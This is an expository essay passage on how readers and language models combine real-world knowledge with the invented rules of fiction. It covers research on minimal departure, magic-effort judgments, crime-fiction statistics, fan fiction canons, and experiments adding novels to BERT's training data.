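Inference was harder, and all groups had trouble working out further consequences of the strange assumptions. Friend reports that readers with little literary training did no better than chance on such inferences and that only trained readers had any success. Graesser and colleagues also found that slower readers were more accurate. Working out what follows from backward time seems to take effort that most readers don't make, while inferences that rely on normal time come easily.

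Friend predicts that a story should be harder to understand when it makes readers reject more of their ordinary assumptions, and interprets the results here as confirming this. As with Twin Earth, readers change the fact they are told to change but not most of what would follow from it.

If authors are like their readers, a predictor shouldn't always work out those consequences either. A writer who makes time run backward in a village may still have the villagers boil water before making tea. Lightman seems to have thought harder about his villages than most of his readers did, and a predictor of his book would need to work out the consequences as he did. In more casual writing, the better guess may often be that everything except the stated change stays normal, even where that is logically inconsistent with the change.

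*The literary genre effect* describes an experiment in which participants read one of two stories that were identical except for a single word, which made one version science fiction and the other realism. Participants who read the science fiction version reported putting more effort into working out what the story's world was like, but no more into understanding the characters' minds or the plot. The groups didn't differ in how well they understood the story.

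Readers reported their own effort, so the result may partly reflect what people think science fiction demands. Still, it fits Friend's point about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where readers accept that a planet is a computer and still expect characters to be embarrassed by ordinary things. A predictor could respond to the one changed word in a similar way, by spreading its probability over more kinds of doors, food and vehicles without changing its predictions about jealousy.

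### What readers learn from fiction

Readers also take beliefs away from stories, which is relevant to whether fiction reflects the world or people's picture of it. In *The Representation of Fictional Information*, Gerrig and Prentice (1991) put made-up facts in short stories and found that they affected readers' later judgments about what to believe. In a second experiment, readers also kept the fictional information partly separate from what they knew about reality. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that people form a hybrid of the two.

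Readers who know a subject are less easily misled by fiction about it. In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997), students read stories containing weak and unsupported claims. The claims influenced the students' beliefs when the story took place at another school, but not when it took place at their own. The researchers had expected this, because they thought students would examine the claims closely enough to reject them only if they knew the setting. On their account, disbelieving something in a story takes effort. That may help explain why errors such as chloroform knocking people out instantly persist in thrillers, since few readers know enough to reject them.

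### Young children and pretend play

Children begin to combine invented facts with real ones very early. Gong and Shtulman describe experiments in which two-year-olds watched someone dip a brush in pretend paint and stroke it over a toy pig. The children understood that the pig was now covered in paint, as it would be if the paint were real. By the age of three, children can act out fairly complicated chains of cause and effect in pretend play and tell which actions should work.

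Children also distinguish fictional worlds from the real one and from each other. Salomon and Rips cite evidence that preschoolers know Batman can't touch them or Elmo. In other experiments they summarize, children learned the rules of a fantasy and used them to predict what would happen next in it, but tended not to apply fictional ideas to real situations. So even young children can follow both ordinary causes and a story's special rules.

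These abilities don't show that young children assume more realism in stories than adults do. A child who expects pretend paint to stick might have a stronger preference for reality than an adult, or might simply know few of the conventions that lead adults to expect something else. An adult who has read a dozen vampire novels has a reason to expect a vampire to burn in the sun that a four-year-old usually lacks. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare children and adults who know a genre equally well.

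### Aliens with two eyes and a head

In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals living on another planet. Although the animals didn't have to resemble real ones, most people drew creatures with features typical of animals on Earth. Gong and Shtulman mention two of these features: bilateral symmetry (matching left and right sides) and a head where the sense organs are concentrated.

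In *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*, Ward and Patterson (2002) say that the result extends beyond students to fiction authors, design engineers and other creative people, and to inventions other than animals. People who invent toys, for example, give them parts that real toys have, such as balls and remote controls.

People choose which features to keep based partly on which ones they know occur together. In later experiments, people who were told that an alien was intelligent, was emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs gave it a more human shape than people who were told about less central human traits or none. The one highly intelligent species that people know well has two arms, and people seem to keep this connection between intelligence and body shape even on a planet where it need not hold.

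Recent examples also influence what people invent. In one experiment, 140 children and 60 adults looked at different numbers of made-up animals and then drew their own. All the examples had antennae, four legs and a tail. The more examples the children saw, the more likely they were to give their own animals antennae. Older children and adults drew more original animals when they had seen fewer examples. Authors who have read a lot of science fiction may be influenced in the same way by the many examples they have seen.

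Ward's finding supports the claim that inventors change a few things and keep the rest, but they keep features of Earth's animals, not facts about alien life. No one has seen an animal from another planet. If biologists discovered some that looked like mats of moss, a predictor that relied on this discovery would do worse on older stories about aliens than one that predicted eyes and legs. Knowledge of what Earth's animals are like, and of how people use them as a model, helps in predicting fiction about aliens.

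### Harder and easier magic

People judge the difficulty of spells partly by the laws of nature, even though magic breaks those laws. In 2017, Shtulman and Morgan asked American adults to compare pairs of spells that students at Hogwarts, the school in the *Harry Potter* novels, might have to learn. Most thought it would be harder to learn to levitate a bowling ball than a basketball. A bowling ball is heavier and so harder to lift by hand, but a spell that removes the need for support has no obvious reason to depend on weight.

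Gong and Shtulman repeated the work in China, where magical events don't form a separate genre as they do in Western fantasy. Their studies included 466 adults. Fifty of them had to choose which spell was harder in each of 18 pairs. Their choices followed everyday causes 79% of the time for physical spells, 81% for biological ones and 74% for psychological ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group could also answer "equally difficult", which lowered the figures to 42%, 54% and 61%, compared with 33% for guessing.

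How often participants chose the expected spell varied widely between pairs. With the third answer available, 80% thought it harder to lengthen someone's teeth than their hair, but only 24% thought it harder to turn coal into gold than into silver. In a further study, participants explaining their answers gave the expected reason 72% of the time when they had picked the expected spell, but only 17% of the time when they had answered differently. For example, the expected reason that a computer is harder to shrink than a chair was that it has more intricate parts.

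In one test, separate groups rated only the harder or only the easier version of each spell, and their ratings didn't differ significantly. People may need to see both versions before they think about a detail such as a ball's weight. If so, this would limit how much everyday physics shapes a story, because authors seldom put two such spells side by side.

For *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) asked 195 Americans to rank ten spells on a frog by the effort each would take. Changing the frog's color ranked as the easiest and conjuring it into existence as the hardest. In a second study, they told 340 people that turning a frog purple takes ten magic points, then asked how many points other spells would take. One group rated spells such as levitating a frog by one foot or conjuring a frog, while a separate group rated more extreme versions,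 such as levitating the frog by 100 feet or conjuring a cow. Every extreme version got a higher median rating, although no participant saw both versions. A third study with 479 people, with its analysis registered in advance, gave the same result.

The result may differ from Gong and Shtulman's failed test because the purple frog gave both groups the same starting point. McCoy and Ullman's changes were also much larger. Splitting a frog into 200 frogs instead of two is a bigger step than going from a basketball to a bowling ball.

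McCoy and Ullman asked participants how much fantasy they had read, watched and played, to check whether these rankings came from books and films about magic rather than from what people know about objects. In the first study, rankings by people with high and low exposure correlated at 0.96 or more, and the later studies found no effect of exposure either. McCoy and Ullman suggest that people's expectations shape the stories instead, and that young wizards at Hogwarts learn levitation early because readers expect it to be easy.

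The check isn't conclusive, because the average participant reported a fair amount of exposure and people may be able to learn the ranking from a few famous films. All of McCoy and Ullman's participants were also in the United States. The Chinese results help address this limitation, but Gong and Shtulman's participants were university students judging Hogwarts spells and may well have known the books.

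Stage magic provides evidence from outside stories. Griffiths (2015) found that people consider some magical transformations better tricks than others. For example, turning a glass of milk into a white dove is more compelling than turning the dove into milk, according to *Intuitions about magic track the development of intuitive physics* (Lewry, Curtis and colleagues, 2021). Lewry and colleagues compared adults' interest in tricks with the age at which babies first react to the same impossibility. Psychologists estimate that age by showing babies an impossible event, such as a toy car apparently passing through a wall, and checking whether they look at it longer than at a possible one.

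In the first experiment, 319 adults rated how interesting they found ten tricks. Tricks that broke principles babies grasp earlier tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.59 between a trick's average rating and the age at which babies grasp the principle. A second experiment, with 350 adults and nine tricks, found a correlation of −0.63, and a third found the same pattern when people rated how surprising the events were. Nine or ten tricks are very few for estimating a correlation. Lewry and colleagues also used their results to predict when babies would grasp a principle that nobody had yet tested. They estimated 2.3 months, but the uncertainty range began before birth.

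These ratings measure what people find interesting to watch, which isn't the same as what an author will write. If anything, they suggest that a storyteller who wants to impress readers has a reason to break the most basic principles. McCoy and Ullman's results suggest that the storyteller will make spells that break those principles the hardest to cast. If a tired apprentice in a story can manage only one more spell, a predictor with some sense of everyday physics should assign a higher probability to a floating cup than to a cow conjured out of the air.

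That sense is closer to the rough knowledge people use to move furniture than to textbook physics. McCoy and Ullman's participants judged that conjuring a frog would take about four times as much effort as levitating one. Lifting a 30-gram frog by one foot takes about 0.09 joules of energy. Making its mass out of energy would take about 2.7 quadrillion joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², or some 30 quadrillion times as much. A predictor that used the formula to estimate the effort of spells would be badly wrong about nearly every wizard in fiction. It would do much better with people's rough knowledge, which is accurate enough about real facts such as cows being heavier than frogs.

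## What fantasy and fan fiction keep and what they change

Knowing about cows and frogs helps a predictor guess which spell will exhaust a wizard, but no real animal breathes fire, so knowledge of nature wouldn't lead it to expect that dragons do. Under minimal departure, a dragon in a story should breathe air like any other reptile until the author says otherwise. Yet fantasy readers expect it to breathe fire because they know dragons from other books. If most of what a predictor needs for fantasy comes from other books, it could become very good at predicting fantasy while learning rather little about reality.

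### Facts that only a genre can supply

In traditional zombie films, zombies can't run. A predictor can learn this only from zombie stories, since real corpses don't walk. Friend, who discusses dragons and zombies, accepts that such conventions are good reasons to depart from reality. The more realistic interpretation of a whole book can also be wrong. Henry James meant *The Turn of the Screw* as a ghost story, but an influential Freudian reading takes its narrator to be deluded. The Freudian reading is more realistic, because people do have delusions and ghosts don't exist. A predictor that always preferred the realistic explanation would too often expect the ghosts in ghost stories to turn out to be delusions.

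People who read many texts of one genre build up what Ryan calls a generic landscape. In the landscape of fairy tales, dragons are evil and spit fire, some animals can talk but others can't, and heroes and princesses love each other forever. Lasting love is possible in real marriages too, but it is much less reliable there.

Friend also considers a more radical suggestion from the philosopher Derek Matravers, that readers who don't yet know a work's genre should assume anything might be true in it, and should treat reality as the background only of realistic texts. If this is right, step 2 of the argument about prediction fails for fantasy, and a model would have to learn each genre's background from books in that genre.

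Friend replies that conventions cover too little to do this. In the Grimms' fairy tale "The Frog Prince", a princess's most precious possession, a golden ball, falls to the bottom of a well. A talking frog offers to fetch it if she promises to love him. She promises and then runs off. Convention explains why the frog can talk, but the tale doesn't explain why he can reach the ball when she can't, or why she runs away. Readers work this out from what they know about wells, frogs and how a princess would probably feel about a frog.

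Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* has less convention to rely on. While arguing with his wife about her spending, Rick Deckard complains that they could have saved up for a real sheep to replace their electric one. At his "mood organ", he hesitates between a setting that would end his rage and one that would make him angry enough to win the argument. Readers a few pages into the book don't yet know how a mood organ works or why anyone would own an electric sheep, but they can see why each setting tempts Deckard.

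Friend points out that readers can also tell that a real sheep is worth more than an electric one. In reality, a live sheep costs much less than a convincing robot would, but readers infer the real sheep's higher value from Deckard's scorn for the fake. For this passage, knowing how people feel about substitutes is more useful than knowing about sheep.

Friend's reply concerns how many facts conventions can supply, but a predictor's loss also depends on how often each fact matters. A novel about a dragon may mention its fire a few dozen times, while people climb stairs, get hungry or resent their brothers on nearly every page. Ryan applies the same assumptions about motives to Martians, trolls and elves. Conventions may help more each time they apply, because they often decide the turning points of a plot, but they don't help much in predicting what happens between those points.

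### Worlds that won't keep still

Some books don't give readers a stable world to learn. In Jasper Fforde's *Thursday Next* novels, a detective can enter works of literature, and the border between reality and fiction keeps shifting. Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, uses these novels to find the limits of minimal departure. Mikkonen agrees that no story can undermine every assumption readers bring from reality, and argues that some literary devices work by playing on those assumptions.

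Mikkonen's exception, the suspension of modal claims, is that readers of such books should avoid strong assumptions about what is possible, necessary or accidental in them. A reader can still assume that tea is hot in Fforde's world without assuming that nobody could climb into the teapot.

A predictor can follow this rule by hedging. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a character stepping into a novel and that happens, the loss is about 20 bits. Giving the event a 1% chance instead reduces that loss to 6.6 bits, but adds about 0.015 bits each time the event could have happened and didn't. Hedging therefore lowers the average loss if the event happens more than about once in 900 opportunities. The predictor can keep its model of reality, as long as it leaves a little more probability for events the model doesn't cover.

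Ryan thinks minimal departure fails completely only for texts built systematically on contradiction, such as nonsense rhymes. Such texts make up a very small part of fantasy.

### Sorting the words of one passage

A scene from the first *Harry Potter* novel combines several kinds of background knowledge. Harry and his friends are running from Filch, the school caretaker. They duck under Peeves, a poltergeist whose shouts are giving them away, and slam into a locked door at the end of the corridor. They push at it, Ron moans that they are done for, and they hear Filch's footsteps. Hermione snarls at the others to move over, grabs Harry's wand, taps the lock and whispers "Alohomora", the spell that opens doors.

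The predictable words in this scene have roughly four sources:

- **Everyday physics.** Pushing doesn't open a locked door. Running feet make a noise that people can hear before the runner arrives.
- **Human motives.** Pupils who are breaking the rules want to avoid the caretaker, and the caretaker heads for the shouting. Ron despairs and Hermione loses patience, as frightened people do.
- **Genre convention.** Magic comes out of a wand when someone says a strange word, and a rescue tends to arrive when the footsteps are close.
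- **The book's own rules.** Peeves floats, so people can duck under him. The word for opening a door is "Alohomora" and not one of the other spells.

The spell is the hardest word to predict, and predicting it requires more than one of these sources. If a predictor knows 85 spells and considers them equally likely, its loss on "Alohomora" is log₂ 85, or about 6.4 bits. A predictor that also understands that the children are trapped behind a locked door might give the word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. The reduction of 5.4 bits requires both an ordinary fact about locked doors and the invented fact that "Alohomora" opens them.

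*Harry Potter and the Action Prediction Challenge from Natural Language* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) tests this kind of guess. The original novels contain only 432 uses of spells, too few to train a model, so the researchers collected 82,836 from fan fiction. They gave several small models up to 128 tokens of text before each spell and had them predict which of 85 spells came next. Always choosing the most common spell, the killing curse, was right 11.5% of the time. The best model, a neural network that processed the words in order, was right 35.1% of the time and had the correct spell among its top five guesses 64.4% of the time.

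A much simpler model that only counted the words in the scene reached about 32%, so most of the improvement over always guessing the killing curse didn't require tracking the order of events. On 208 scenes that led to frequent spells, human annotators were right 39.2% of the time, slightly less often than the neural network at 41.3%. Nobody could get every answer right, because writers often have several reasonable spells to choose from or want to surprise the reader.

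The neural network never predicted "Colloportus", which closes a door. In 14 of the 41 scenes where that was the answer, it chose "Alohomora", which opens one. When the answer was "Nox", which puts out a wand's light, it was right only 6 times and answered "Lumos", which turns the light on, 36 times. The spells it preferred were five or six times as common in the training data. The network had learned to recognize that a scene was about a door or a light, but often not whether the door was open or the light already on. To predict these spells correctly, it would have to keep track of those states, which work the same way for real doors and lights.

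Today's language models are far larger than these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the mistakes show where knowledge of ordinary objects would reduce the loss on fantasy further than word associations alone could.

### True mechanisms, false odds

Magic changes what can happen in a story, but a detective novel can change how often things happen without breaking any law of nature. In *Fiction as Model Theory*, Hill observes that murder mysteries keep a realistic background but follow an unrealistic formula. As far as Hill can tell, no real murder has taken place in a closed society of intriguing suspects and ended with a detective's completely surprising revelation.

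In mystery novels, as in real life, most murder victims and most murderers are male. For *Statistics of Mystery Novels* (2021), Lohr and several volunteers read a random sample of 40 books from the 655 nominated between 1946 and 2020 for the Edgar Award, an American prize for mysteries. Lohr estimated an average of 3.55 murder victims per book. About 80% of victims were male, close to the 77% in FBI reports from 1985 to 2019. Her estimated counts imply that about 76% of murderers were men, compared with 89% of real offenders whose sex was known.

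None of the murderers in the books Lohr read got away with it, whereas police in the United States cleared only 61% of homicides by arrest in 2019 and 54% in 2020. Lohr also noticed that minor characters who tried to blackmail a murderer always came to a bad end, and that in 42% of the novels the protagonist did something unbelievably stupid near the end, such as meeting the suspect alone in an abandoned warehouse. A predictor of mysteries should expect such scenes even if sensible detectives would avoid them.

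British television departs further from the real figures. Improbable Research's *Murder, murder, murder in the UK, real and imagined* (2014) reproduces the abstract of a comparison between the series *Midsomer Murders* and a police region in Scotland. The series had 217 homicides by 105 killers, or about two victims each, while the region had 55 homicides by 53 killers. Planned killings, poisonings and female killers were more common in the series. The real killings were mostly unplanned, and drunk or drugged attackers often used kitchen knives, fists or feet.

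The German crime series *Tatort* mostly uses real poisons but makes them unusually deadly. *Poisoning cases in the German crime series Tatort* (Ellerbeck and Seifert, 2022) analyzed 45 episodes. The poisons included cyanide, strychnine and carbon monoxide, along with a few invented ones such as Zytrex 3 and Laposan 31. In most of the episodes someone died of the poison, although people survive most real poisonings. This is probably partly because many real poisonings are accidents, while a crime series is mostly about murder.

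Nearly all the episodes showed or described symptoms, but very few explained how the poison worked. A predictor of crime scripts therefore gains from knowing that a person who swallows cyanide soon collapses, but seldom from knowing that cyanide kills by stopping cells from using oxygen.

Fictional murderers also use poison much more often than real ones. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a report on most US states in 2017, found that killers used a firearm in 72.9% of homicides and a sharp instrument in 10.7%. Blunt instruments, bodily force and strangulation came next, and no other known method reached 1%. If a predictor uses these figures and the victim in a country-house mystery turns out to have been poisoned, its loss is more than 6.6 bits. If it instead gives poison a probability of one in eight, its loss is 3 bits.

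Films in general misrepresent how people die. In *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025) sorted by cause more than 68,000 film deaths from a fan-written database. Heart disease accounted for about 1% of them, compared with 20% of American deaths in 2021. Diabetes, which killed more than 100,000 Americans that year, didn't appear. The film figures are rough because the sorting relied on keywords and fans may be more likely to record spectacular deaths. But *This is the End*, a separate analysis of popular films, also found that most of the main death-related events were attacks and that medical and natural deaths were rare.

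Talbot (1982), in *Moral Mirror Image of Crime*, went further, comparing crime fiction with Canadian statistics and concluding that it was unrelated to real crime rates. Lohr's figures for male victims suggest that this is too strong. Writers seem to keep real proportions where changing them wouldn't help the plot, and to change what readers buy a mystery for, such as cunning, variety and punishment.

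Fiction can still teach a model how things work. A model can learn from a crime novel that a locked window keeps people out and that a jealous man may lie about where he was, even if it would badly misjudge from the novel how often such men commit murder. To predict both novels and police records well, it could store these mechanisms once and keep separate odds for each kind of text. The risk is that it applies the odds from one kind to the other.

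### Measuring an invented society

Researchers have also tracked who meets whom, and who dies, in George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a fantasy series about rival noble families, dragons and the walking dead. For *Narrative structure of A Song of Ice and Fire* (2020), Gessey-Jones, Connaughton and colleagues read all 343 chapters of the series' five books and recorded every pair of characters who met or clearly knew each other. They found 2,007 characters, of whom 1,806 interacted with someone.

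A study of the characters in George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire* concluded that their social network resembles real ones. The number of characters in a chapter settles at around 35, a typical size for bands of hunter-gatherers. Of the 24 viewpoint characters, the 14 major ones have an average of 154 contacts. This is close to 150, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who co-wrote the study, estimated as the number of stable relationships a person can usually maintain.

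The agreement with Dunbar's number is weaker than it sounds, because the matching figure is an average over characters who range from Davos Seaworth, with 72 contacts, to Jon Snow, with 214. The counts also cover everyone a character met or knew of over the whole series, even people who have died, while Dunbar's number concerns relationships at one time.

One other measure was slightly unrealistic. In real networks, people with many contacts tend to know others with many contacts. By the fifth book, this tendency had very slightly reversed. Gessey-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the story being told from major characters' viewpoints, which means readers meet most minor characters only when a major one does.

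The timing of deaths shows the difference between a world and a telling of it even better. Gessey-Jones and colleagues counted the gaps between the deaths of characters who appear in more than one chapter. Let X be the length of a gap. Waiting is "memoryless" if

P(X > n + m | X > m) = P(X > n)

meaning that a reader who has already waited m chapters without a death has learned nothing about how much longer the wait will be. Counted in chapters, the gaps fit this rule, with an average of about 1.7 chapters. Counted in days on the calendar of Martin's world, they don't fit it at all. Deaths come in clusters with long quiet periods between them, and the lengths of the gaps follow a pattern similar to the one researchers find in many real human activities.

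Martin seems to have rearranged a fairly natural history into an order that keeps readers nervous, though the evidence depends on a fan-compiled calendar in which many dates are educated guesses. If the calendar is right, a predictor needs both patterns. The natural one helps it guess which events belong to the same battle, and the memoryless one means that a quiet chapter doesn't make the next chapter more likely to be quiet.

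The television version, *Game of Thrones*, has far more violent deaths than an ordinary society would. *Death is certain, the time is not* (Lystad and Brown, 2018) followed 330 important characters through seven seasons. By the end, 186 had died, only two of them from natural causes. The paper cites an estimate of about 40 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people in the Middle Ages. At that rate, a group of 330 would lose about one member every eight years. These characters are mostly rulers and soldiers in a civil war, so their risk of violent death should be much higher than average, but that doesn't easily explain why so few die of illness.

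Men died sooner than women in the series, and commoners sooner than nobles. Lystad and Brown point out that real homicide shows similar patterns, with men making up 80% of victims. After they adjusted for other factors, only changing sides and featuring very prominently independently predicted death. Characters who changed sides were safer, perhaps partly because those who live longer have more chances to do so, while very prominent characters were at greater risk. No real population has a risk factor like prominence, which depends on how much attention the writers give a character.

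### Fan fiction's layered background

Fan fiction takes its background from reality and from a canon, the original work whose characters and setting its writers take over. The canon already differs from reality. Ryan says that readers construct the world of a sequel or spin-off to be as close as possible to the original, which they construct to be as close as possible to the actual world. In *The Force Awakens*, the seventh *Star Wars* film, Luke Skywalker is the son of Darth Vader. An earlier film establishes this, and nothing in reality or in *The Force Awakens* does.

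Friend's formula for the real truths that remain in a story, R − X(F), can be extended to include this. Let C be the canon, X(C) the real truths it excludes and S(C) the facts it adds. The background of a fan story F is then

[(R − X(C)) + S(C)] − X(F)

The writer of a *Harry Potter* story starts from reality, drops the fact that words can't unlock doors, and adds the school, the characters and the spells. A fan fiction writer then removes something from that world, such as the deaths of Harry's parents. Readers must then also remove the scar he got when they died and his miserable childhood with his aunt and uncle. As in a story where Napoleon wins at Waterloo, the writer states one change and leaves readers to work out the others.

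Fan fiction makes minimal departures from canon instead of reality. Canon holds unless the story changes it, so a predictor that defaults to the real world will make mistakes. When a character in Harry Potter fan fiction sends a letter, for example, an owl should deliver it, not the post office.

Stories that fans label "alternate universe" reverse some of these changes. A typical one keeps Hermione's intelligence and her arguments with Ron but makes them both work in a coffee shop in a world without magic. The characters still come from canon, but the setting comes from the real world, so most of the real truths in X(C) return, including the one about words and doors. A predictor needs the label, or some other early clue, to determine which parts of the background come from canon and which from the real world. It can then use what it learned about customers and late shifts from ordinary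 texts.

Fans also share conventions that appear in neither canon nor reality, such as a favorite food that one popular story gave a character and hundreds of others copied. These conventions can differ between groups of fans. *Capturing Differences in Character Representations Between Communities* (Kang, 2024) compared the *Harry Potter* novels with posts on a Reddit forum and stories on Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site. Both groups of fans gave secondary characters more attention than the novels did, but each group favored different ones, perhaps partly because discussing a book differs from writing a story. Still, knowing the novels wouldn't be enough to predict which minor character is likely to appear.

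Like a shared model of reality, a stored canon helps a predictor because many stories use it. If the canon's departures from reality take 40,000 bits to write down, and each fan story would otherwise need 2,000 bits to state the departures it uses, storing them once saves bits overall from the 21st story on.

Many canons easily exceed that number. Milli and Bamman (2016), in *Beyond Canonical Texts*, collected nearly 6 million stories based on 9,246 canons from FanFiction.net, an average of about 650 stories per canon. Popular canons have far more, and many have only a few. Learning the rules of Hogwarts in detail would therefore improve a predictor's overall accuracy much more than learning those of a novel with three fan stories.

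### What fan writers change

Milli and Bamman compared how often characters were mentioned in ten older works, including *Pride and Prejudice* and the Sherlock Holmes stories, and in the 100 most-reviewed fan stories for each. In the fan stories, the main characters' share of mentions rose slightly at most, while less prominent characters' share rose a lot. Mentions shifted from Elizabeth Bennet to Mr. Darcy and from Holmes to Watson. Women's share of character mentions rose from 40.1% in the original works to 42.4% in fan fiction, a small difference but very unlikely to be due to chance.

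These are again mostly changes in frequency. Darcy keeps his name, his pride and his house in Derbyshire, but he appears more often. A predictor trained only on Austen would have learned his character but would underestimate how soon he appears. Other changes go further. Milli and Bamman's list of what fans do to canon includes new settings, alternative endings, invented characters and different relationships, and *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (2019) says that fans often try to subvert the original as well as extend it.

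Fan fiction writers write about fairly ordinary things, even when the original story is about a war between wizards. *Analyzing Network Effects on a Fanfiction Community* (2019) describes a collection of 6.8 million stories in which romance with humor was the most common combination of genres. Knowledge of courtship, embarrassment and jokes presumably helps more in predicting such stories than knowledge of battle spells.

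Fan fiction is also less separate from published fiction than its reputation suggests. *FicSim* (2025) introduces a dataset for testing how well models compare long stories. It reports a study that found no significant difference in style between fan stories and the works that inspired them, including the *Harry Potter* novels. It also notes that publishers have sold former fan stories with little changed except the characters' names. Without the original names, a predictor loses its clearest sign of which canon the story came from. But the characters still act much as they did, so knowing the canon may still help a predictor that can recognize them by their behavior.

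### Canon and fan fiction in training data

Language models have learned the most famous canons well. In 2023, Kent Chang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 short passages from novels with one character's name removed and no other names left in. The name is nearly impossible to guess from such a passage alone, so a correct answer suggests that the model has memorized text from the book. The models did best on books that people often quote on the web, notably popular science fiction and fantasy. This evidence is early, and newer models have long since surpassed the two tested.

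A model could complete the scene at the locked door because it has memorized the page, without understanding the book's world. Fan fiction is a better test of whether it can apply canon's rules, because it uses the same spells in new scenes. A model is also likely to see most of its examples of spells in fan fiction. The collection that Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez built from fan fiction contained about 190 times as many uses of spells as the novels did.

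Developers rarely publish complete lists of their training texts, so the amount of fan fiction used to train leading models is mostly unknown. But enough fan fiction exists to matter, since Milli and Bamman's collection alone contained about 55 billion tokens in 44 languages. It was more than 50 times as large as BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers used to train several early language models, and more than a tenth the size of Google Books.

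But the existence of all this text doesn't show that a particular model trained on it. According to *FicSim*, later stories on Archive of Our Own are relatively unlikely to appear in training data collected from the web, because of newer restrictions and the lack of an official channel for automated downloads. Some may still appear, and the restrictions don't remove stories copied earlier. Even an exact count of the stories in the training data wouldn't show what a model had learned from them. Finding that out requires experiments that change the training data.

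### Which real knowledge survives in each genre

"Hard" science fiction, whose authors try to follow the laws of nature, probably keeps the most textbook physics. Hill cites the astronomer and novelist Michael Brotherton, who says that writing it can mean going back through a spreadsheet to adjust physical details to a planet's gravity. If gravity is half as strong as on Earth and there is little air, a thrown ball goes about twice as far, and an author who has done the calculation will write the scene accordingly. A predictor that can do the same calculation has a lower loss. Hill adds that plenty of popular science fiction has shaky science and audiences who don't mind, so the equations are less useful there.

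The physics that survives in fantasy and fairy tales is the everyday kind people use to carry buckets and open doors. Human motives survive too, as does much of what we know about families, rank and friendship. *Topology Analysis of Social Networks Extracted from Literature* (Waumans, Nicodème and Bersini, 2015) suggests that *Harry Potter* may owe part of its success to placing a familiar kind of social network in a fantasy world. Real geography and history matter much less in an invented kingdom, except where the author has borrowed from them. George R. R. Martin drew on the Wars of the Roses, so knowing how English nobles betrayed one another in the fifteenth century may help slightly in predicting what happens in Westeros.

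Detective fiction keeps nearly all the mechanisms and places of real life, as does most realistic film drama. But detective fiction is an unreliable guide to how likely events are, especially murder, illness and the capture of the guilty. Fan fiction keeps what its canon kept, unless the writer moves the characters to a realistic setting such as a coffee shop, in which case it can keep more of reality than the canon did. Nonsense verse may keep little besides grammar and rhyme.

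Human motives carry over into more of these genres than any other kind of real-world knowledge. Authors can drop gravity more easily than they can drop characters who want something, because readers have trouble following a plot when they can't tell what anyone wants. But authors keep the motives that they and their readers recognize, so a mistaken idea about why people act could carry over just as easily as a correct one.

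## Experiments that vary the fiction in training data

Reading novels closely can suggest what a predictor would gain from them, but to find out what a model actually learns, researchers change the amount of fiction in its training text and compare the results. Most of these experiments test whether training on fiction makes a model better at other things, while the argument about prediction says that knowing about the world helps a model predict fiction. The experiments are still relevant to the argument, because if knowing how people behave makes novels easier to predict, a model trained on novels should tend to acquire that knowledge.

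### Adding novels to an encyclopedia

The first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, learned to predict text from novels alone. Its training text, BookCorpus, had roughly 7,000 books and covered popular genres such as romance and fantasy. OpenAI then trained it further on examples of the tasks it would be tested on. It did modestly better than earlier systems on standard language tests, as Roland and So recount in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). This shows that stories can teach a model enough English for further training to build on, but there was no matching model trained on other text to show what fiction in particular contributed.

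Roland and So point out that much of what a model learns from fiction alone is the structure of English, which it could have learned just as well from an encyclopedia. They therefore trained two versions of BERT, a model that Google developed soon after the first GPT. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, not just the ones before. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

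On novels that neither model had seen, the Wikipedia model guessed 54% of the hidden words correctly and the mixed model guessed 66%. The mixed model's average loss was 1.03 bits per word lower, so it typically gave the right word about twice the probability. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the mixed model did slightly worse, guessing 63% of the words compared with 65%, and its loss was about 0.23 bits per word higher.

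Many of the hidden words are ones like "the" and "to", which a model can often predict from grammar alone, so the 54% doesn't mean that an encyclopedia supplies half of what a reader needs for a novel. To find out how much the Wikipedia model's factual knowledge helped, an experimenter would need a third model that had learned English grammar but few facts.

The gain of 1.03 bits also has several possible sources. Novels use different words from encyclopedias, put speech in quotation marks and are often written in the first person. A model could learn all of this without learning anything about how people behave. Replacing the novels with half a billion words of letters or interviews would show how much of the gain comes from conversational English.

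The mixed model did slightly worse on Wikipedia, but this doesn't show that it learned anything false from novels, because it had also trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text. Comparing the two models does show that fiction contains a lot of predictable structure that a model doesn't learn from an encyclopedia. How much of that structure concerns the real world depends on which words became easier to predict.

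### Which words became easier to predict

Although the mixed model did worse on Wikipedia overall, it did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, most of them related to people and conversation. These include pronouns such as "you", "she" and "him", the verbs "know", "want", "say" and "asks", and words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would". The mixed model did worse on first names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it did worst compared with the Wikipedia model.

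A model often needs facts about a particular person to predict "Michelle" in an encyclopedia article, and novels about invented people don't supply them. For "she", it has to keep track of someone the passage has already mentioned, which works the same way whether that person is real or invented. The different results for the two words therefore point to general knowledge of people more than to knowledge of particular people, places or events. This fits the evidence from fantasy and detective stories, where authors freely change history and how common murder is but keep characters who want things.

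A simpler possible explanation, though, is that the mixed model may have learned how quoted speech usually goes, and not much about the speakers. Encyclopedia articles seldom address anyone as "you", so the Wikipedia model had few examples to learn from. Roland and So found that "wouldn", the part of "wouldn't" before the apostrophe, appeared only inside quotation marks in their Wikipedia test passages. The list of improved words also includes "scorer" and the signs for pounds and euros, which knowledge of people can't easily explain.

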